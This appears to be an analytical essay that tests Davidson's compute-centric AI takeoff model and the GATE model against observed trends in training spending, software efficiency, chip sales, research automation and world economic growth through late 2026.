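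Most of this discrepancy predates the playground. The slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* already put growth over the previous decade at about tenfold a year. So the trend barely changed after 2023, and the playground was wrong mainly because Davidson expected growth to slow. He had halved the measured rate of software progress. He had also expected the cost of the largest training run to rise from about $10 million in 2022 to $4 billion in 2030, slightly more than doubling each year. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost $400 million to train, so more than half of that rise, measured on a log scale, happened in under three years.

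Davidson's published ranges for investment apply to the period after investors "wake up". The first two rows below give these ranges as yearly multiples. The third row comes from his slides and includes AI's help with research.

| Yearly growth | Conservative | Best guess or median | Aggressive | Epoch AI's trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 2-fold | 2.6-fold | over 100-fold | 2.6-fold |
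| Software efficiency | 1.1-fold | 1.4-fold | 7.4-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute during takeoff | 3-fold | 20-fold | 100-fold | 12-fold |

All three trends fall inside the ranges, but this is an easy test to pass when a range runs from 2 to over 100. The ranges also assume a world that has already recognized AI's potential, in which Davidson expected AI investment to grow to trillions of dollars a year. Training budgets were growing at his best-guess rate for that world while total investment was still far smaller.

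Whether the software result fits within Davidson's aggressive values depends on which input explains it. In the takeoff model, the growth rate of software efficiency equals the growth rate of cumulative research times the returns to research. Davidson uses continuous growth rates, so threefold annual growth is about 110% a year. If research grows at his best guess of 25%, returns have to be 4.4, just inside his aggressive limit of 5. If returns stay at his best guess of 1.25, research has to grow by 88%, more than twice his aggressive value of 40%.

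The "Crunch time" update adopted the second explanation, because separate work by Epoch AI supported returns close to 1.25. That explanation puts one input far outside its range, but Davidson's own data allow a less extreme one. He had estimates of research growth between 2012 and 2020 of 20% for computer vision, 36% for language and 42% for graphs, and he used the computer vision figure. With the language figure, returns of about 3 are enough, and both inputs stay inside their ranges.

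Epoch AI's trend for physical computation closely matches the model's variable. Software is harder to match, because the model's variable is the savings that better algorithms would bring to training AGI, and researchers can measure savings only on existing systems. Some improvements, such as carefully tuned settings, help one family of AI models but don't carry over to the next, while others become more valuable as training runs grow. Critics think Epoch AI's method overstates progress, but even if algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year, effective compute still grows six- or sevenfold, well above 2.5-fold. If newer methods for training reasoning models have raised software progress to tenfold a year, as johncrox thought possible, the total is about 45-fold.

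Sales of AI chips have also grown faster than Davidson expected. He wrote that somebody who wanted to spend $100 billion on AI chips "simply couldn't", because the data-centre revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was about $10 billion in 2022. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026), the company's latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres. Its data-centre sales have therefore roughly doubled every year. Davidson's aggressive value for growth in chip spending was 40%, but that input covers all the world's chips and excludes price rises. Production of AI chips can grow much faster for a while by taking factory capacity from other products.

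### How much research AI could do

In the central "Crunch time" scenario, AI could automate 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025 and 20% by the end of 2026. The closest published evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). In October, the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the two- to four-hour research tasks that people gave them, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models.

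The 46% figure does not measure how much research is automated. People choose which tasks to give an agent, and probably favour those it can manage. The figure leaves out projects that take a person weeks. It also counts tasks equally, whereas Davidson weights them by what people earn from doing them. Agents fail more than half the time, so someone may have to check every result. On the other hand, Davidson counts a task as readily automatable if a year of engineering would be enough to automate it, so a task that AI fails at today may already meet that definition.

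The conversion depends heavily on how much of the work is suitable. If tasks of up to four hours make up half of AI research by value and agents succeed at 46% of them, AI could do about 23% of research, close to the scenario's 20%. If such tasks make up only a fifth, AI could do about 9%. The growth rate is a slightly better test, because the unknown share of suitable work cancels out if it stays constant. Automation doubles in a year in the scenario, while OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months.

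Spending on AI is a poor measure of how much of a researcher's core work it does. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $50,000 a month. At johncrox's rate of $500 a month for each 1% of a researcher's core work, AI would be doing all of that work, which the failure rates rule out. The estimate is too high because OpenAI doesn't pay list prices, and because people use cheap AI for work they would never have paid a person to do.

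The central scenario's 20% automation is plausible but unconfirmed. The aggressive scenario was wrong to predict full automation by the end of 2026, but one of the early signs it predicted did appear: mathematics and computer science papers in which AI had done most of the research. In October 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how well computers can approximate the best answer to hard puzzles. AI can evidently produce such a proof before it can reliably write the code that serves models, which a single percentage of automated tasks doesn't show.

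The start of takeoff also differs between the two versions of the takeoff model, from 2036 in the original run to 2026 in the updated one. No available measure can settle which is right. In 2023 Davidson inferred that AI could do less than 1% of cognitive work, because 1% would be worth about $500 billion a year and estimates put the AI market at $10 billion to $100 billion. But revenue reflects what customers already pay for, and is weak evidence of how much more AI could do if firms reorganised around it.

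### GATE's missing trillions

GATE's variables are easier to check, because investment and output appear in ordinary statistics. The default run invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025. In late 2025, Nvidia's revenue was running at roughly $230 billion a year, about 1% of GATE's figure. GATE's investment also includes research, and a full count of actual spending would add buildings, power and other companies' chips. Even if these tripled the total, it would be less than 3% of GATE's figure.

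Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons for the difference that their switches don't represent. Investors may expect regulation to block the use of AI, or governments to tax unusually high returns. They may doubt that robots will become cheap enough for physical work. They may also dislike risks they can't quantify, or follow what everyone else does.

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson attributes slow investment to limited supply. He argues that beyond a certain point extra money achieves little, because it takes time to build factories and train specialists. GATE lets the planner overcome this limit by paying several times the normal price. A much steeper penalty for rapid expansion would probably bring GATE's first years closer to reality, and unlike the explanations based on investors' psychology, it would not require changing the equations.

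GATE's default run also has world output growing by 23% in 2027. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast 3.2% for that year. GATE's figure has effectively failed already, because it depends on investment in 2025 that nobody made. Turning on the model's switches for research spillovers and investor uncertainty doesn't fix this, because around 15% of world output still goes into AI in 2025.

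### Fast research, ordinary growth

Computing and AI research have grown rapidly so far, while the world economy has grown at an ordinary rate. Open Philanthropy published a table that helps test whether the takeoff model can produce this combination. It gives median doubling times for three quantities at various points before full automation. The last column adds recent rates based on Epoch AI's trends and the IMF forecast.

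| Years to double | 10 years before | 5 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before | Recent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 to 2.3 |
| World output | 21.1 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 | about 22 |

Software looks like what the models predict one or two years before full automation, chips like what they predict two to five years before, and the economy like what they predict ten or more years before, so no single preset matches all three.

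The software row mostly shows that the model started too slow, so by itself it is a weak reason to expect full automation soon. Algorithms were already improving about this fast before 2023, and the early columns are slow because Davidson halved the rate. Halving the recent rate in the same way gives a doubling time of 1.3 years, which is still typical of about two years before full automation in his runs.

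World output is more informative about the model's structure. If AI can readily automate a share *x* of tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*), however strong the bottleneck from human work. Suppose *x* goes from 10% to 20% over two years. Output then rises by at least

(1/0.8) / (1/0.9) − 1 = 12.5%

or about 6% a year on top of normal growth. Davidson thought that allowing for physical labour might halve such effects. World growth would still roughly double, to about 6%, and no setting for the bottleneck can prevent that.

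A run can avoid this for a few years if AI research is much easier to automate than other work. At the model's wake-up point, AI can do 20% of AI research tasks but only 6% of tasks in the wider economy. With a strong bottleneck, 6% automation adds about 6% to output, or perhaps 3% after the allowance for physical work. Spread over several years, this gain would be hard to see in world growth figures.

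The takeoff model can probably reproduce conditions in late 2026, but only with fast values for investment and the ease of automating research, and a slow value for the bottleneck in the wider economy. The three standard presets move all of these in the same direction. Even with mixed settings, the match can't last, because world growth has to accelerate once AI can do a large share of ordinary work. These conditions are harder to reproduce in GATE, even briefly, because its planner adopts better AI throughout the economy immediately.

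### Can a few years of data refute the presets?

Defenders of the takeoff model can reply that it deliberately leaves out deployment lags. Davidson trusts it more for predicting AI's capabilities than for predicting their impact, and has warned that economic signs might appear only long after AI had become dangerous.

Pointing to a lag is a good reply to anyone who cites 3% growth as proof that AI has stalled, but a lag also weakens the part of the feedback loop in which a richer economy pays for more chips. The part that runs through AI research may still work, because Davidson expected short lags where there are no customers to persuade and fewer regulations to satisfy. OpenAI's heavy use of its own agents supports that expectation. But unless the theory states how long the lag is, it fits any rate of world growth, so growth figures can't be evidence for or against it.

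Another reply is that one history can't refute a range. So far, this is clearly right for dates. In the standard Monte Carlo analysis, 1% of runs reach full automation by late 2025 and 10% by 2029. In the version with lower training requirements, 10% do so by the beginning of 2027. The absence of full automation so far therefore rules out less than a tenth of the runs in either version, and barely helps to choose between them. Davidson's aggressive preset reaches full automation in 2027, a date that hasn't passed yet.

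Individual inputs are easier to test, but the result depends on what the outer values mean. If they are percentiles, as Epoch AI describes them, one input in ten should fall outside its range, so research growth of 88% would be surprising but not a serious problem for the model. If they are hard limits, as Open Philanthropy describes them, and research grew that fast after the wake-up point, all 10,000 runs would have used the wrong value for research growth.

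### The playground in 2026

Epoch AI does not appear to have announced a revision or retirement of the 2023 playground. When it launched the playground, Epoch AI said it was still developing the model and invited comments. The code remains public but has no formal release and is still labelled "work in progress". The results in the *Takeoff speeds report* also differ from those on the website. A development copy of the site, with the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, gives a median AGI date of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years, compared with 2043 and 2.9 years in Open Philanthropy's summary.

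The only substantial update to the playground's inputs seems to be the one johncrox made in early 2025, when it still had its original growth rates. Forecasters have since built other models, such as the AI Futures Model. Anyone who still uses the 2023 presets should first replace the growth rates for past years, because otherwise even the aggressive preset may greatly underestimate how much effective compute AI developers have in 2026.
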